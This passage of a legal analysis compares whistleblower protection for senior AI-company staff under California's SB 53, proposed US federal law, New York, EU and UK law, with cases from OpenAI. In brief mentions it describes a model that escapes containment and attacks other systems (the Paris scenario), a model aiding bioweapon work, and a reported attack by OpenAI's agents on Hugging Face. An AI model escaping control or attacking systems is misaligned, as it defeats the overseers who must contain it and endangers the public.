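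Senior staff who report anonymously are easier to identify because fewer people have the same information. If three people attended the meeting at which the chief executive overruled the safety team, an account of that meeting has few possible sources.

At least once a quarter, the company must share these reports, and its responses, with its officers and directors. A vice president can therefore warn the board anonymously, though the warning might take three months to reach it. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company has no duty to share it with that person. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), described a similar clause as a prohibition on sharing. The enacted text is weaker because it does not forbid the company from showing the report to an accused chief executive.

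### Remedies and penalties

SB 53 uses the same two-step test for causation that section 1102.6 of the Labor Code sets for other Californian whistleblowers. Once a covered employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company bears the heavier burden of proof. If she wins, the court may order the company to pay her legal fees.

She can also ask for a temporary order while the case continues, such as one that stops the company from dismissing her. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and it must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. This could help a head of safety more than damages would, since a company may release the model long before any trial. The company can still discipline her for unrelated conduct.

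Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each false statement and each failure to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. The law sets no such penalty for retaliating against a whistleblower. The maximum fine for that remains $10,000, under section 1102.5. A company might argue that even this fine does not apply where only SB 53 protected the whistleblower's report, although the Institute for Law & AI appears to assume that it does.

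Senior employees often hold shares worth far more than their salaries. The San Francisco Public Press noted that SB 53 does not mention agreements that let a company take back shares from someone who criticises it. A clause that took an employee's shares because she had written to the attorney general would probably still be unlawful, either as retaliation or as a contract that prevents disclosure. A clause that gave the board general discretion over her shares would be harder to challenge, because she would have to prove why the board used that discretion.

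### How the definition narrowed

The earliest versions of SB 53's whistleblower rules were more explicit about senior staff than later ones. The 27 February version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defined "employee" to include corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers "involved with assessing, managing, or addressing" risk. It covered ordinary employees whether or not they worked on safety. The 27 March version kept this definition.

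The San Francisco Public Press reported that early drafts also covered board members, but neither of these versions names them. An outside director who advised the company on safety without pay might have qualified as an unpaid adviser, but most directors of a large company would probably have had to argue that they were employees or contractors.

Both versions also had a gap that affected chief executives. They protected reports to the attorney general, to federal authorities and to "another employee" with authority to investigate. The bill protected chief executives, but not when they reported to an outside director, who is not an employee. By July the bill also protected reports to "a person with authority over the employee", and the final law has similar wording.

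Industry groups objected to the number of people the bill protected. In a letter reproduced by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies warned that whistleblowers could abuse the protection and damage a developer's trade secrets and reputation. They accepted protection for officers, writing that limiting protection to people involved in critical risk, "as well as corporate officers", would help to prevent abuse. But they complained that the critical-risk group could include anyone who worked on testing or on trust and safety. They also opposed calling contractors employees, and suggested the term "covered person" for both.

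The decisive amendments came between 2 and 5 September 2025 and replaced dozens of lines of the bill, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The February and March versions had covered some outsiders through the phrase about assessing, managing or addressing risk. The new definition of "covered employee" used almost the same phrase to limit which insiders could report a catastrophic risk. Contractors lost their protection, and the final text no longer mentions corporate officers.

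It is unclear whether legislators meant to leave officers out. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis of the 5 September version, lists the removal of contractors among the recent amendments but does not mention officers. Legislators may have thought the reference to officers was unnecessary because most officers are employees. They may equally have wanted to protect only officers who work on safety.

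Sunny Gandhi, whose organisation Encode co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that the definition was narrower because AI companies feared for their trade secrets and public image, and because protecting more people might lead to more unfair use of the law. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, said he could not recall the details of the late amendments. Two of the bill's early supporters, the Signals Network and Oakland Privacy, criticised the result.

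Gandhi's point about numbers is a reasonable argument for leaving out thousands of junior staff who have no access to test results, but a poor one for leaving out officers, because a company has only a few of them. The point about secrets applies more strongly to officers, who know the most valuable ones. But they can already take those secrets to the attorney general if they suspect a violation, subject to the limits in section 1102.5.

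The trade groups still opposed this part of the bill in September. They argued that California should not rewrite its whistleblower law for one industry, and that researchers often disagree about what counts as a danger. The second point is fair, although the "reasonable cause" standard was designed for such disagreements. Their claim that existing law dealt with the problem was weaker, because they cited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as protection for people who report dangers to public health, but it protects reports of fraud and violations of securities rules.

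### Which senior posts are covered

No court appears to have interpreted "covered employee" yet. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the term could be read broadly to include anyone with some responsibility for information security, because the theft of a model can be a critical safety incident. It could also be read narrowly to include only members of the safety team who work on catastrophic risks.

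The dispute over senior staff is mostly about the word "responsible", which can describe the person who does a task or the person accountable for it. A chief executive rarely runs a safety test, but she is accountable to the board for the safety of everything the company builds. If accountability is enough, she has a stronger claim to protection than most engineers.

Courts must interpret SB 53 "liberally" to achieve its purposes, which supports the broad reading. The trade groups' July letter also supports it, because the groups assumed that similar wording could cover many people. However, the legislature replaced "employee" with a narrower term just before it passed the bill, and a court will want that change to have some effect. If the broad reading makes every executive responsible for every risk, the new term excludes hardly any senior staff.

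An executive may be able to use the company's own documents as evidence that she is covered. A large developer's framework must describe how its internal governance puts its safety procedures into practice, and this may identify the posts that approve a model. Every frontier developer must also tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by sending each of them a written notice every year and having them acknowledge it. An executive who has signed an acknowledgement can show that the company regarded her as covered. A company might try to remove an executive's protection by not sending her the notice, but it shouldn't be able to.

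The table applies the final text to seven posts at a hypothetical frontier developer. "Clear" means the answer follows fairly directly from the text, and "arguable" means a court could decide either way.

| Post | Can she report a violation? | Can she report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law? |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Clear yes if the board can dismiss her; arguable for a founder who controls the board | Arguable: she is accountable for every risk but may do none of the safety work |
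| Chief scientist | Clear yes | Arguable: her case is strong if she approves tests or safeguards, and weak if she only directs research |
| Head of safety | Clear yes | Clear yes |
| Vice president for products | Clear yes | Arguable: her case is weak unless she helps decide whether a model is safe to release |
| General counsel | Clear yes, unless she reveals confidential legal advice | Arguable: her case is stronger if she oversees incident reports |
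| Outside director | Clear no | Clear no |
| Contractor who tests models | Usually no; arguable if she works full time for one company on a long contract | Usually no; arguable for the same reason |

A job-duties rule such as the one in *Garcetti* usually denies protection for warnings that employees give as part of their jobs. SB 53 has the opposite effect. It protects a developer's head of safety most clearly because giving warnings is part of her job, and it may not protect an executive whose job has little to do with risk.

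SB 53 may not protect a vice president for products. Suppose she learns at a safety briefing that a model gives expert help with a biological weapon. The head of safety tells no one outside the room, and the chief executive orders the launch to go ahead. The vice president might argue that she is a covered employee because she manages risk when she chooses a launch date. If a court disagreed, the company could lawfully dismiss her for writing to the attorney general, unless she had reasonable cause to believe that the launch also violated some law. SB 53 would not protect her for telling the head of safety instead, because it protects reports to a covered employee only when the person making them is covered too.

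The second level of SB 53 has no exception for legal confidences, but a general counsel who is a covered employee is still bound by her duties as a lawyer. California lets a lawyer reveal a client's confidences to prevent a crime that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, but this does not cover a danger that breaks no law. She could therefore lose her licence for reporting such a danger, even if the company could not dismiss her for it.

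Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymous yearly summary that combines reports from covered employees. The summary may therefore show how often people use the law but not how many of them are senior.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would remove most of this uncertainty. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in the Senate as S.1792 in May 2025, with co-sponsors from both parties, and the companion House bill is H.R.3460. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whether or not they worked on safety.

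Five of the seven people in the table would have clear protection as employees: the chief executive, the chief scientist, the head of safety, the vice president for products and the general counsel. A founder who controls the board might still not qualify as an employee. The contractor would gain clear protection. Covering former employees also helps senior staff, because a company may still control their shares after they resign.

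The outside director is the hardest case. She could argue that her fee makes her an independent contractor, since American tax law generally treats directors' fees as self-employment income. But a court could easily reject that argument, because a contractor usually works for a company, while a director helps to govern it. If Congress wants to protect directors, it should name them in the statute.

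The bill also counts as a violation any failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths, so the vice president would not have to estimate casualties. As introduced, the bill protects reports to federal regulators, the US Attorney General and Congress, and reports inside the company to a supervisor or to someone with power to investigate. Her letter to a state attorney general might also be protected, since the bill's list includes law enforcement agencies.

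The board should again count as a chief executive's supervisor. But the violation is a company's failure to respond to a danger, and the chief executive normally decides how the company responds. The bill would therefore help her most when the board had overruled her, for example by ordering her to keep using a model she wanted to shut down.

Supporters tried to pass the bill in the Senate by unanimous consent in September 2026. This procedure passes a bill without a recorded vote, but a single senator can block it by objecting. The bill does not appear to have become law. Even without an objection, the House would still have had to pass it. Bills not enacted by the end of the current Congress on 3 January 2027 lapse, so supporters may have to reintroduce it.

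### New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, New York's statute on frontier AI, in December 2025. But according to the San Francisco Public Press, AI employees will depend on the state's existing whistleblower law when they report "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety".

New York's law, section 740 of the state's Labor Law, protects most senior staff better than SB 53 does. It has no equivalent of SB 53's "covered employee" and also protects former employees and individual contractors. The Institute for Law & AI notes that it can apply to significant harm to even one person. The vice president for products who learned about the biological weapon would have a much stronger claim if she worked in New York rather than California. An outside director would again have to argue that she was a kind of contractor.

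Unlike California, New York usually requires an employee to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a chance to correct the problem before she reports to a public body. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes her supervisor already knows and will not act. A vice president who objects to her chief executive before writing to the attorney general has met the condition. A chief executive would presumably have to go to her board first.

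Illinois's general whistleblower law also protects employees who in good faith report a substantial and specific danger, even if the danger breaks no law. Senior employees there do not need a whistleblower clause in SB 315, the state's AI safety measure, to be protected when they report such a danger. A clause could still help if it covered directors or added a confidential channel, but it could do harm if courts read a narrow definition in it as a limit on the general law. SB 53 avoids that problem by stating that it does not limit anyone's rights under section 1102.5.

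Congress could displace some of these state protections through the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a proposed federal law on advanced AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the bill so that it would displace only "less stringent" state AI laws. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. The other reported changes concern incident reports, audits and AI systems that help build their successors, not whistleblowers.

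Section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 would probably survive a bill in that form because they are general employment laws, not AI laws. SB 53 is an AI law, so its protection for reports of catastrophic risk is more likely to be overridden. But if the federal act gave whistleblowers no protection, California's rules would be more stringent on that subject and should remain in force.

The outcome is harder to predict if Congress adds a whistleblower clause. Suppose the federal clause covered contractors and directors but protected only reports of lawbreaking. SB 53 would then protect fewer people but more kinds of reports, making it less stringent than the federal law in one respect and more stringent in the other. A court that compared the two laws as a whole might hold that the federal law displaces California's rules, and a head of safety would then lose her protection for reporting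 a danger that breaks no law. Congress could avoid this by expressly preserving state whistleblower laws.

In December 2025, President Trump also tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. He ordered the US Attorney General to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold broadband funding from states that kept them, as the San Francisco Public Press reported. A presidential order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 remains in force unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it.

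## How do the European Union and the United Kingdom treat directors and senior managers?

None of the American laws on AI clearly covers outside directors. A European Union law that applies to every industry explicitly does. The United Kingdom protects "workers", a term its courts have extended to include a law-firm partner and a judge. It is still unclear whether the term includes a director who has no contract with the company. But British law protects warnings about some dangers even when no one has broken the law, and the EU's rules mostly do not.

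### Whom the EU protects

The main European law is *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually known as the Whistleblower Directive. It requires member states to pass national laws that meet a common minimum, but they may go further.

Article 4 covers people who learned about a breach of EU law through their work. Its examples include employees, the self-employed, shareholders, contractors' staff and members of a company's "administrative, management or supervisory body", "including non-executive members". It names three kinds of body because board structures differ across European companies. Some have a single board, while many German companies have a management board that runs the business and a supervisory board that oversees it. Outside directors are covered under either structure.

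The Directive defines a work-related setting partly as one in which people could face retaliation if they reported what they knew. This definition fits an outside director's position better than the American control test does, because she can face retaliation for reporting even though nobody supervises her work.

Article 19 bans "any form of retaliation" and gives fifteen groups of examples. Many, such as demotion or a wage cut, apply only to someone with a job. Others could easily happen to a director, including ostracism, damage to her reputation and blacklisting across an industry. Removal from a board is not listed, but the examples are only illustrative, and removal looks very much like a measure "equivalent" to dismissal.

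A whistleblower also has less to prove than under the American contributing-factor test. She must show that she made a report and then suffered a detriment. The court presumes that the detriment was retaliation, and whoever acted against her must prove that the action was based on "duly justified grounds".

Two other rules in the Directive matter to senior staff because they know trade secrets and sign agreements that might limit their rights. A whistleblower may reveal trade secrets if she reasonably believes this is necessary to expose the breach. This helps a general counsel less, because the Directive leaves national protection of lawyer-client confidentiality in place. The second rule is that no agreement can waive a whistleblower's rights, including an agreement to take future disputes to private arbitration.

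How much of this a director can enforce depends on her country. According to Koivula and Koch's guide to the Directive for AI staff, every member state had adopted a law by July 2025, but the European Commission had not yet confirmed that those laws complied. In 2024, the Commission had already found weaknesses in some countries' coverage of breaches and protection of whistleblowers.

### Reporting inside, outside and in public

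The Directive protects reports made through three kinds of channel, each with its own conditions. In all three, the whistleblower must have had reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true and that the Directive covered it.

Companies with at least 50 workers must set up an internal reporting channel. An impartial person must acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgment. The company must open the channel to its workers, but can choose whether to open it to directors and other outsiders. An outside director could therefore be fully protected against retaliation but have no right to use the channel.

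In the European Union, anyone can report straight to a public authority. Member states have to encourage people to report internally first where this would work and the whistleblower sees no risk of retaliation, but they can't make it a condition of protection. A vice president who expects her chief executive to bury a report can therefore go to the authority without telling him. This is more generous than New York's law, under which she is usually expected to tell a supervisor first.

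Protection for an informal warning is less certain. The Directive defines internal reporting broadly, as any communication within the organisation, but it protects internal reports made "in accordance with" the rules on channels. A company might argue that a director who objected at a board meeting, or a vice president who complained to the chief executive in person, had not used the channel. A court could well reject this argument, since accepting it would punish people for raising a problem in the normal way. Repeating the warning through an official channel would still be sensible.

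The conditions for going to the press or the public are stricter. The whistleblower must usually have reported to an authority first and received no appropriate response within three months, or six in justified cases. An internal report that the company ignored is not enough. She can go public at once if she reasonably believes that the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably not work.

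If a head of safety's tests showed that a model about to launch would help people make a biological weapon, she would have a strong case for going public at once. But she would risk her career, because a judge might later find that the danger was not imminent.

### What changed on 2 August 2026

The Directive protects only reports of breaches in particular areas of EU law, such as financial services, product safety and data protection. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act adds the Act to those areas by stating that the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" (quoted in DATUREX's *Reporting of infringements and protection of reporting persons*).

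Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026), people who reported breaches of the AI Act before then had no automatic protection from retaliation, though they might have been protected if the same facts also broke other rules, such as those on product safety. *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), a commentary by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, argued that the AI Act is itself a product safety law, so the Directive already covered it. That argument now matters only for people who reported before 2 August.

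Koivula and Koch warned that some member states might be slow to add the AI Act to their national laws. Such a delay could weaken a whistleblower's lawsuit against a private company, because a directive does not by itself bind private companies. The whistleblower would argue that Article 87 applies directly because it is part of a regulation. No court seems to have ruled on the point, and the new protection is only two months old.

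On the same date, whistleblowers gained a regulator with enforcement powers. According to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, the Act's safety and security rules bind every company that has used, or expects to use, more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model for deployment in the EU, though the Commission's AI Office can make exceptions. The Office was due to begin enforcing the accompanying Code of Practice in August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter.

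The AI Office had opened a reporting channel the previous November. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes it as open to people "professionally connected" to providers of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the Office supervises. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes Commission guidance that includes members of a company's administrative, management or supervisory body in this group. A director can write anonymously in any official EU language, attach documents and answer questions through a secure inbox. According to Pingen, the Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to decide within fourteen whether it is the right authority.

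The Directive treats a report to an EU body like a report to a national authority, so a whistleblower should not lose protection by reporting to the AI Office instead. Koivula and Koch still expect national authorities to offer the strongest protection.

### Which safety concerns the EU leaves out

The channel accepts some reports that the Directive doesn't protect. AIWI quotes the Office as welcoming information about "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", whether or not they break the Act. The Directive covers breaches of rules, including breaches that are very likely to happen, and conduct that defeats a rule's purpose, but it doesn't cover danger as such. An employer could therefore lawfully punish a vice president for reporting a danger that falls outside those categories.

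People who work outside Europe may have no protection either. Koivula and Koch say that whistleblowers are protected only if EU law governs their working relationship with the company. AIWI agrees, and gives the example of a Californian employee, who could use the channel but would have no European protection from retaliation. The two opinions are not independent, because Koch founded AIWI. AIWI also advised on the channel's policies. If they are right, the Directive does not cover most senior staff of American developers, even when those developers sell their models in the EU.

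The largest uncertainty concerns models that a company uses only internally, which is the vice president's situation. Pistillo (2025) calls this an open question in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* and works through the arguments on each side.

One argument for coverage is that the AI Act applies to a provider that puts an AI system "into service", which includes supplying it for the provider's "own use in the Union". Its definition of an AI system does not depend on whether the users are customers or staff. The Commission's guidelines also give use in "internal processes" as an example of placing a general-purpose model on the market.

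Two exemptions in the Act weigh against coverage. One is for systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. The other is for research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. A developer whose engineers use a model to design its successor could try to rely on the first. Pistillo thinks the provisions are consistent. In his reading, internal use can bring a system under the Act unless research is its only purpose, while testing before any internal use stays outside. His reading is careful, but the text is unclear and no court has adopted his interpretation.

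The company's plans for the model also matter. If it intends to sell the model in Europe, its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks (large-scale risks from the most capable models) applies throughout the model's life, including before release. Pistillo treats this duty as separate from the dispute about internal use. A developer that ignored a containment failure in a model it planned to sell in Europe might therefore already be in breach, but might not be if it planned to use the model only internally.

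Uncertainty about the Act's reach may help a whistleblower slightly. She needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the Directive covered her report, and a broad reading of the Act is hard to call unreasonable when specialists disagree.

### The British worker test

The United Kingdom left the EU before the deadline for putting the Directive into national law. Its own rules come from the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added them to the Employment Rights Act 1996. They protect "workers", whom the 1996 Act defines as people with either a contract of employment or another contract to do work personally for someone who is not their client or customer.

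Officers with employment contracts are plainly covered. In *Timis v Osipov* (2018), the Court of Appeal upheld a ruling for Alexander Osipov, whom an oil company had dismissed as chief executive after he raised concerns about how it was run. Two of its non-executive directors were personally liable, together with the company, for more than £1.7 million.

The harder cases concern senior people without such a contract. In the UK Supreme Court's *Clyde & Co LLP and another v Bates van Winkelhof* (2014), the claimant was a solicitor and a member of a law firm run as a limited liability partnership. She received a fixed profit share of £103,000 a year and could vote in elections for the senior partner and management board. In November 2010 she told the firm's money-laundering officers that the head of a Tanzanian partner firm had admitted paying bribes. She said the firm then suspended her, accused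 her of misconduct and, in January 2011, expelled her. The firm denied retaliating.

An employment tribunal ruled that the claimant was not a worker because she was in business on her own account. An appeal tribunal disagreed, but the Court of Appeal sided with the firm, partly because it thought a worker had to be in some way subordinate to an employer. Lady Hale, giving the main judgment in the Supreme Court, remarked on "how much hard work has to be done" to keep the claimant out of the definition of a worker. The claimant worked personally under a contract, and the firm was not her client.

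The court held that she was a worker and could bring a whistleblowing claim. The UKSC Blog (2014) notes that the decision depended on the features of this kind of partnership and does not necessarily apply to others. But the reasoning about subordination applies more widely. According to CIPP's *Limited Liability Partnership Member is a worker* (2014), Hale said that a person can be her own boss and still be a worker, and gave the example of a chief executive who is also the controlling shareholder. A founder in that position might well fail the American control test.

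Claire Gilham, a district judge, complained about courtroom security and workloads after cuts to the courts, and said that she suffered for it. She held an office under statute and had no contract, so she did not fit the definition of a worker. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Gilham v Ministry of Justice* (2019), the question was whether excluding her from whistleblower protection discriminated against her in her enjoyment of freedom of expression under the European Convention on Human Rights.

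The court unanimously held that it was, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Whistleblowing judges* (2019). The government had offered no legitimate reason for excluding judges, and the court interpreted the definition of a worker to include them.

### Directors without a service contract

A British company director is also an office-holder. Many executive directors also have a service contract and can clearly be protected. Some outside directors have a letter of appointment that sets a fee and requires them to attend meetings. After *Bates van Winkelhof*, such a director could argue that she has promised to work personally for a company that is not her client. A director with no contract would have to rely on *Gilham*.

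Cloisters' *Gilham v Ministry of Justice* (2019), a note from a barristers' chambers, says the decision gave whistleblowing rights to judges and "for that matter all office-holders". That is probably too confident, because the ruling depended on the lack of any justification for excluding judges, and a government could offer a justification for excluding directors. It might argue that directors have votes and access to information that other whistleblowers lack.

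In *MacLennan v British Psychological Society* (2024), an appeal tribunal considered an unpaid charity trustee, whose role is fairly close to that of an outside director. It thought that excluding trustees from whistleblower protection might breach the Convention and sent the case back for a tribunal to decide. But in *Sullivan v Isle of Wight Council* (2025), the Court of Appeal refused to extend *Gilham* to a rejected job applicant, although the EU Directive expressly covers job applicants.

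The Employment Rights Act 2025 added sexual harassment to the subjects a whistleblower can report but did not change the test for who counts as a worker. Supporters of an independent Office of the Whistleblower have raised the idea in Parliament several times, but it does not appear to have become law. No British reform of 2025 or 2026 seems to have explicitly extended protection to outside directors.

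### Loyalty and the public interest

The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 countries, including the United Kingdom and every EU member state. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg enforces it and has developed its own test for whistleblowers, which does not exclude senior staff.

Iacob Guja was head of the press department at the Moldovan Prosecutor General's Office. He gave a newspaper two letters that suggested politicians were putting pressure on prosecutors, including one from the deputy speaker of parliament about police officers accused of mistreating detainees. The Office dismissed him. In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the Court accepted that employees owe their employer loyalty and discretion, and that civil servants owe more of both than most people. It then weighed that duty against these considerations:

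- whether he had another effective way to report;
- whether the information was authentic;
- whether he acted in good faith;
- how much the public interest gained from the disclosure;
- how much harm it did to the employer;
- how severe the punishment was.

The Court ruled unanimously for Guja, noting that he had no reliable alternative to disclosing the letters, that they were genuine, and that dismissal was the heaviest penalty available. Moldova reinstated him but dismissed him again within days, and in 2018 the Court found a second violation.

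*Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023) applied the test to a private company. Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC and gave a journalist fourteen corporate tax returns and two covering letters, which a television programme used to report on how multinationals avoided tax. A court in Luxembourg fined him €1,000. The European Court of Human Rights ruled for him by twelve votes to five. It held that disclosing information about lawful conduct can be in the public interest if the information contributes to a debate about whether that conduct is harmful.

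This part of *Halet* could help safety staff, because running a dangerous model may also be lawful and still be a matter of public debate. But it offers them less security than a statute would. The Convention binds states, so a dismissed vice president would have to persuade a national court to apply it to her employer, and the outcome of a test with six considerations is hard to predict.

Rank can still affect the result. In *Gawlik v. Liechtenstein* (2021), a hospital's deputy chief physician told prosecutors he suspected his superior of killing patients. He had checked the electronic records but not the paper ones, which would have shown he was wrong. The Court accepted that his motives were honest but upheld his dismissal, because someone in his position could and should have checked the paper files before making such a grave accusation. A head of safety's access to test results could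 also count against her, as her expertise could under Sarbanes-Oxley. This seems a better way to take account of seniority than to exclude her from protection, since it depends on what she could have checked.

### The vice president and an outside director

Suppose the vice president for safety works in Paris under a French contract, the company also uses its escaping model there, and she writes to the AI Office instead of an American attorney general. She is a worker, and her dismissal three weeks later triggers the presumption of retaliation. The chief executive's claim that he lost confidence in her would have to amount to duly justified grounds for the dismissal. Her case is weaker on whether the law covers the subject of her letter, so she should explain why she thinks internal use falls under the AI Act, mention any plan to release the model in Europe, and add that the model's attacks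 on other systems may have broken existing rules on network security.

A senior manager in London could more easily show that the subject of her disclosure qualifies for protection than she could under SB 53. British law protects her if she reasonably believes that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the health or safety of "any individual" is likely to be endangered. Nobody has to have broken a law, and there is no casualty threshold like SB 53's. She would still need to explain how the model could hurt someone or identify a legal duty that the company had breached.

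She would have more trouble finding someone outside the company to tell. The simplest option is a regulator on an official list, but the list does not appear to include one with general responsibility for frontier AI. She could write to another public body if she reasonably believed her information was substantially true and was not acting for personal gain. She would also need to have warned her employer first, which she had done, and a tribunal would have to find her choice reasonable.

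Causation is harder to prove under UK law than under French law. In the UK, a whistleblower's claim of unfair dismissal succeeds only if the disclosure was the main reason for the dismissal. Under *Osipov*, an employee can meet a lower standard of causation by suing the individuals who dismissed her, and in *Rice v Wicked Vision* (2025) the Court of Appeal let employees use that route against the company as well.

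An outside director of the same company argues that it should stop using the model, loses the vote, and writes to the authorities. The largest shareholder then has her removed. In Paris, the Directive expressly covers outside directors, and the shareholder would have to justify the removal. Her remedy is less clear. The Directive provides for full compensation under national law, but her lost fees may be small, and a court may be reluctant to put her back on the board against the owners' wishes. In London, shareholders can remove a director by majority vote whatever her contract says, so even a director who counts as a worker should expect compensation at most.

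| Person | EU Directive | UK law |
|---|---|---|
| Vice president for safety | Covered as a worker | Covered as an employee |
| Chief executive with a controlling stake | Covered as a worker, board member or shareholder | Probably covered if there is a contract |
| Outside director with a paid letter of appointment | Covered by name | Arguable after *Bates van Winkelhof* |
| Outside director with no contract | Covered by name | Uncertain; depends on how far *Gilham* extends |
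| Report of a danger that breaks no law | Usually outside | Covered if someone's health or safety is at risk |

### Has protecting directors made companies harder to run?

There appears to be no published evidence that directors have used the EU Whistleblower Directive to keep their seats or stop boards from acting. The Directive has required protection for board members in companies of every kind across the EU since December 2021. If directors were regularly misusing it, business groups would have had good reason to collect examples.

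The absence of evidence is fairly weak support for the European approach, because nobody seems to have looked for it. Member states must send the Commission yearly figures on how many reports authorities received, how many investigations followed, and how much money was lost or recovered. They don't have to record how senior the whistleblowers were or what happened to their companies afterwards. Many countries also passed their laws late, so disputes about directors have had little time to reach the courts.

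The Directive also lets companies remove a director for a reason unconnected with her report, as long as they can prove it, and requires member states to penalise anyone who knowingly reports something false. Its most likely drawback is that a board will hesitate to replace a poor director who has recently made a report. This hesitation could do harm without ever appearing in a court case or an official statistic, so we cannot tell from the European figures how often it has happened.

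## Do senior AI staff need legal protection?

The EU's rules protect people at the top of a company from retaliation. One objection is that senior staff can look after themselves. A chief scientist may already be rich, rival companies would gladly hire her, and she can take a concern straight to the board. If these advantages protect her well enough, leaving her out of the law would do little harm.

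Recent disputes at AI developers provide some evidence on whether senior staff need legal protection, but nearly all the well-documented ones happened at OpenAI, so they may reveal more about one company than about the industry. The table lists what each person did separately from what followed, because resigning, warning the board and publicly criticising an employer are different acts, and a dismissal after a warning is not necessarily retaliation. No court appears to have found that any of these people suffered unlawful retaliation.

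| Person | Post | What the person did | What followed | Retaliation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist and director, OpenAI | Warned the board about the chief executive | Lost his board seat, later resigned | No known claim |
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer, OpenAI | Reportedly shared similar concerns with the board | Later resigned | No known claim |
| Jan Leike | Head of a safety team, OpenAI | Objected internally, resigned, then criticised the company | Joined a rival | No known claim |
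| Ryan Beiermeister | Vice president, OpenAI | Objected internally to a product | OpenAI dismissed her | OpenAI denies any link |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Researcher, OpenAI | Resigned and criticised the company | Risked his shares, then kept them | The company withdrew the threat |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Researcher, OpenAI | Warned the board about security | OpenAI dismissed him | Alleged |
| Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang | Researchers, OpenAI | Raised concerns internally and worked with outside safety groups | OpenAI dismissed them | Alleged; OpenAI denies it |
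| A former engineer | xAI | Raised concerns about a chatbot | xAI dismissed the engineer | Alleged in a lawsuit |

### Warnings to OpenAI's board

Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and sat on its board, so few employees of any company have had better access to its directors. He reportedly compiled a list of 20 times he believed Sam Altman, the chief executive, had misled other executives, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Press reports said that Murati had also shared concerns about Altman with the board. Fortune (2024) reported that she often had to settle arguments between the company's safety researchers and its commercial team.

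The board dismissed Altman in November 2023. According to Transformer, the directors reportedly believed he had misled them, most notably by falsely telling one director that another wanted to remove a third. About 95 percent of the staff then signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and bring him back. Altman returned, and Sutskever and two outside directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their board seats. Fortune (2024) describes all three as focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

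An investigation later concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board in March 2024. That conclusion is a reason not to treat Sutskever's list as proven. But the investigators reportedly offered employees no confidential way to share what they knew, so anyone who came forward with evidence against Altman risked him finding out.

Senior staff at OpenAI had access to the board, and the directors listened and acted, but their decision to remove Sam Altman lasted less than a week. Most of the staff wanted to keep working for him, and the board could not run the company without them. A senior person who accuses a chief executive may therefore have to keep working for him if the board backs down, a risk that an engineer complaining about a manager usually doesn't take.

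Sutskever left in May 2024 and Murati that September. No public evidence shows that OpenAI forced either of them out. A whistleblower statute might not have helped them much, though. Sutskever's list was about Altman's honesty, and a chief executive can mislead his colleagues without breaking a law or endangering the public. Even if the list had qualified as a protected disclosure, American employment law would probably not have protected his board seat, or Toner's and McCauley's.

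### Resigning and speaking out

Leike's case is the best evidence that senior people can speak out without a statute to protect them. He and Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people. Leike resigned in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said his team had been short of computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20 percent of the company's total.

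Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, soon hired him. John Schulman, another OpenAI founder, also moved there, and Sutskever started his own company. In 2025 Altman claimed that Meta had offered several OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. People in such demand don't need a court to get their old jobs back.

A resignation can also have public effects. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a widely shared warning that AI could wipe out humanity. Soon afterwards, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed "pacing" the most advanced research, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Other events were pushing them in the same direction, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, so it is hard to know how much Coxon's resignation influenced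 them.

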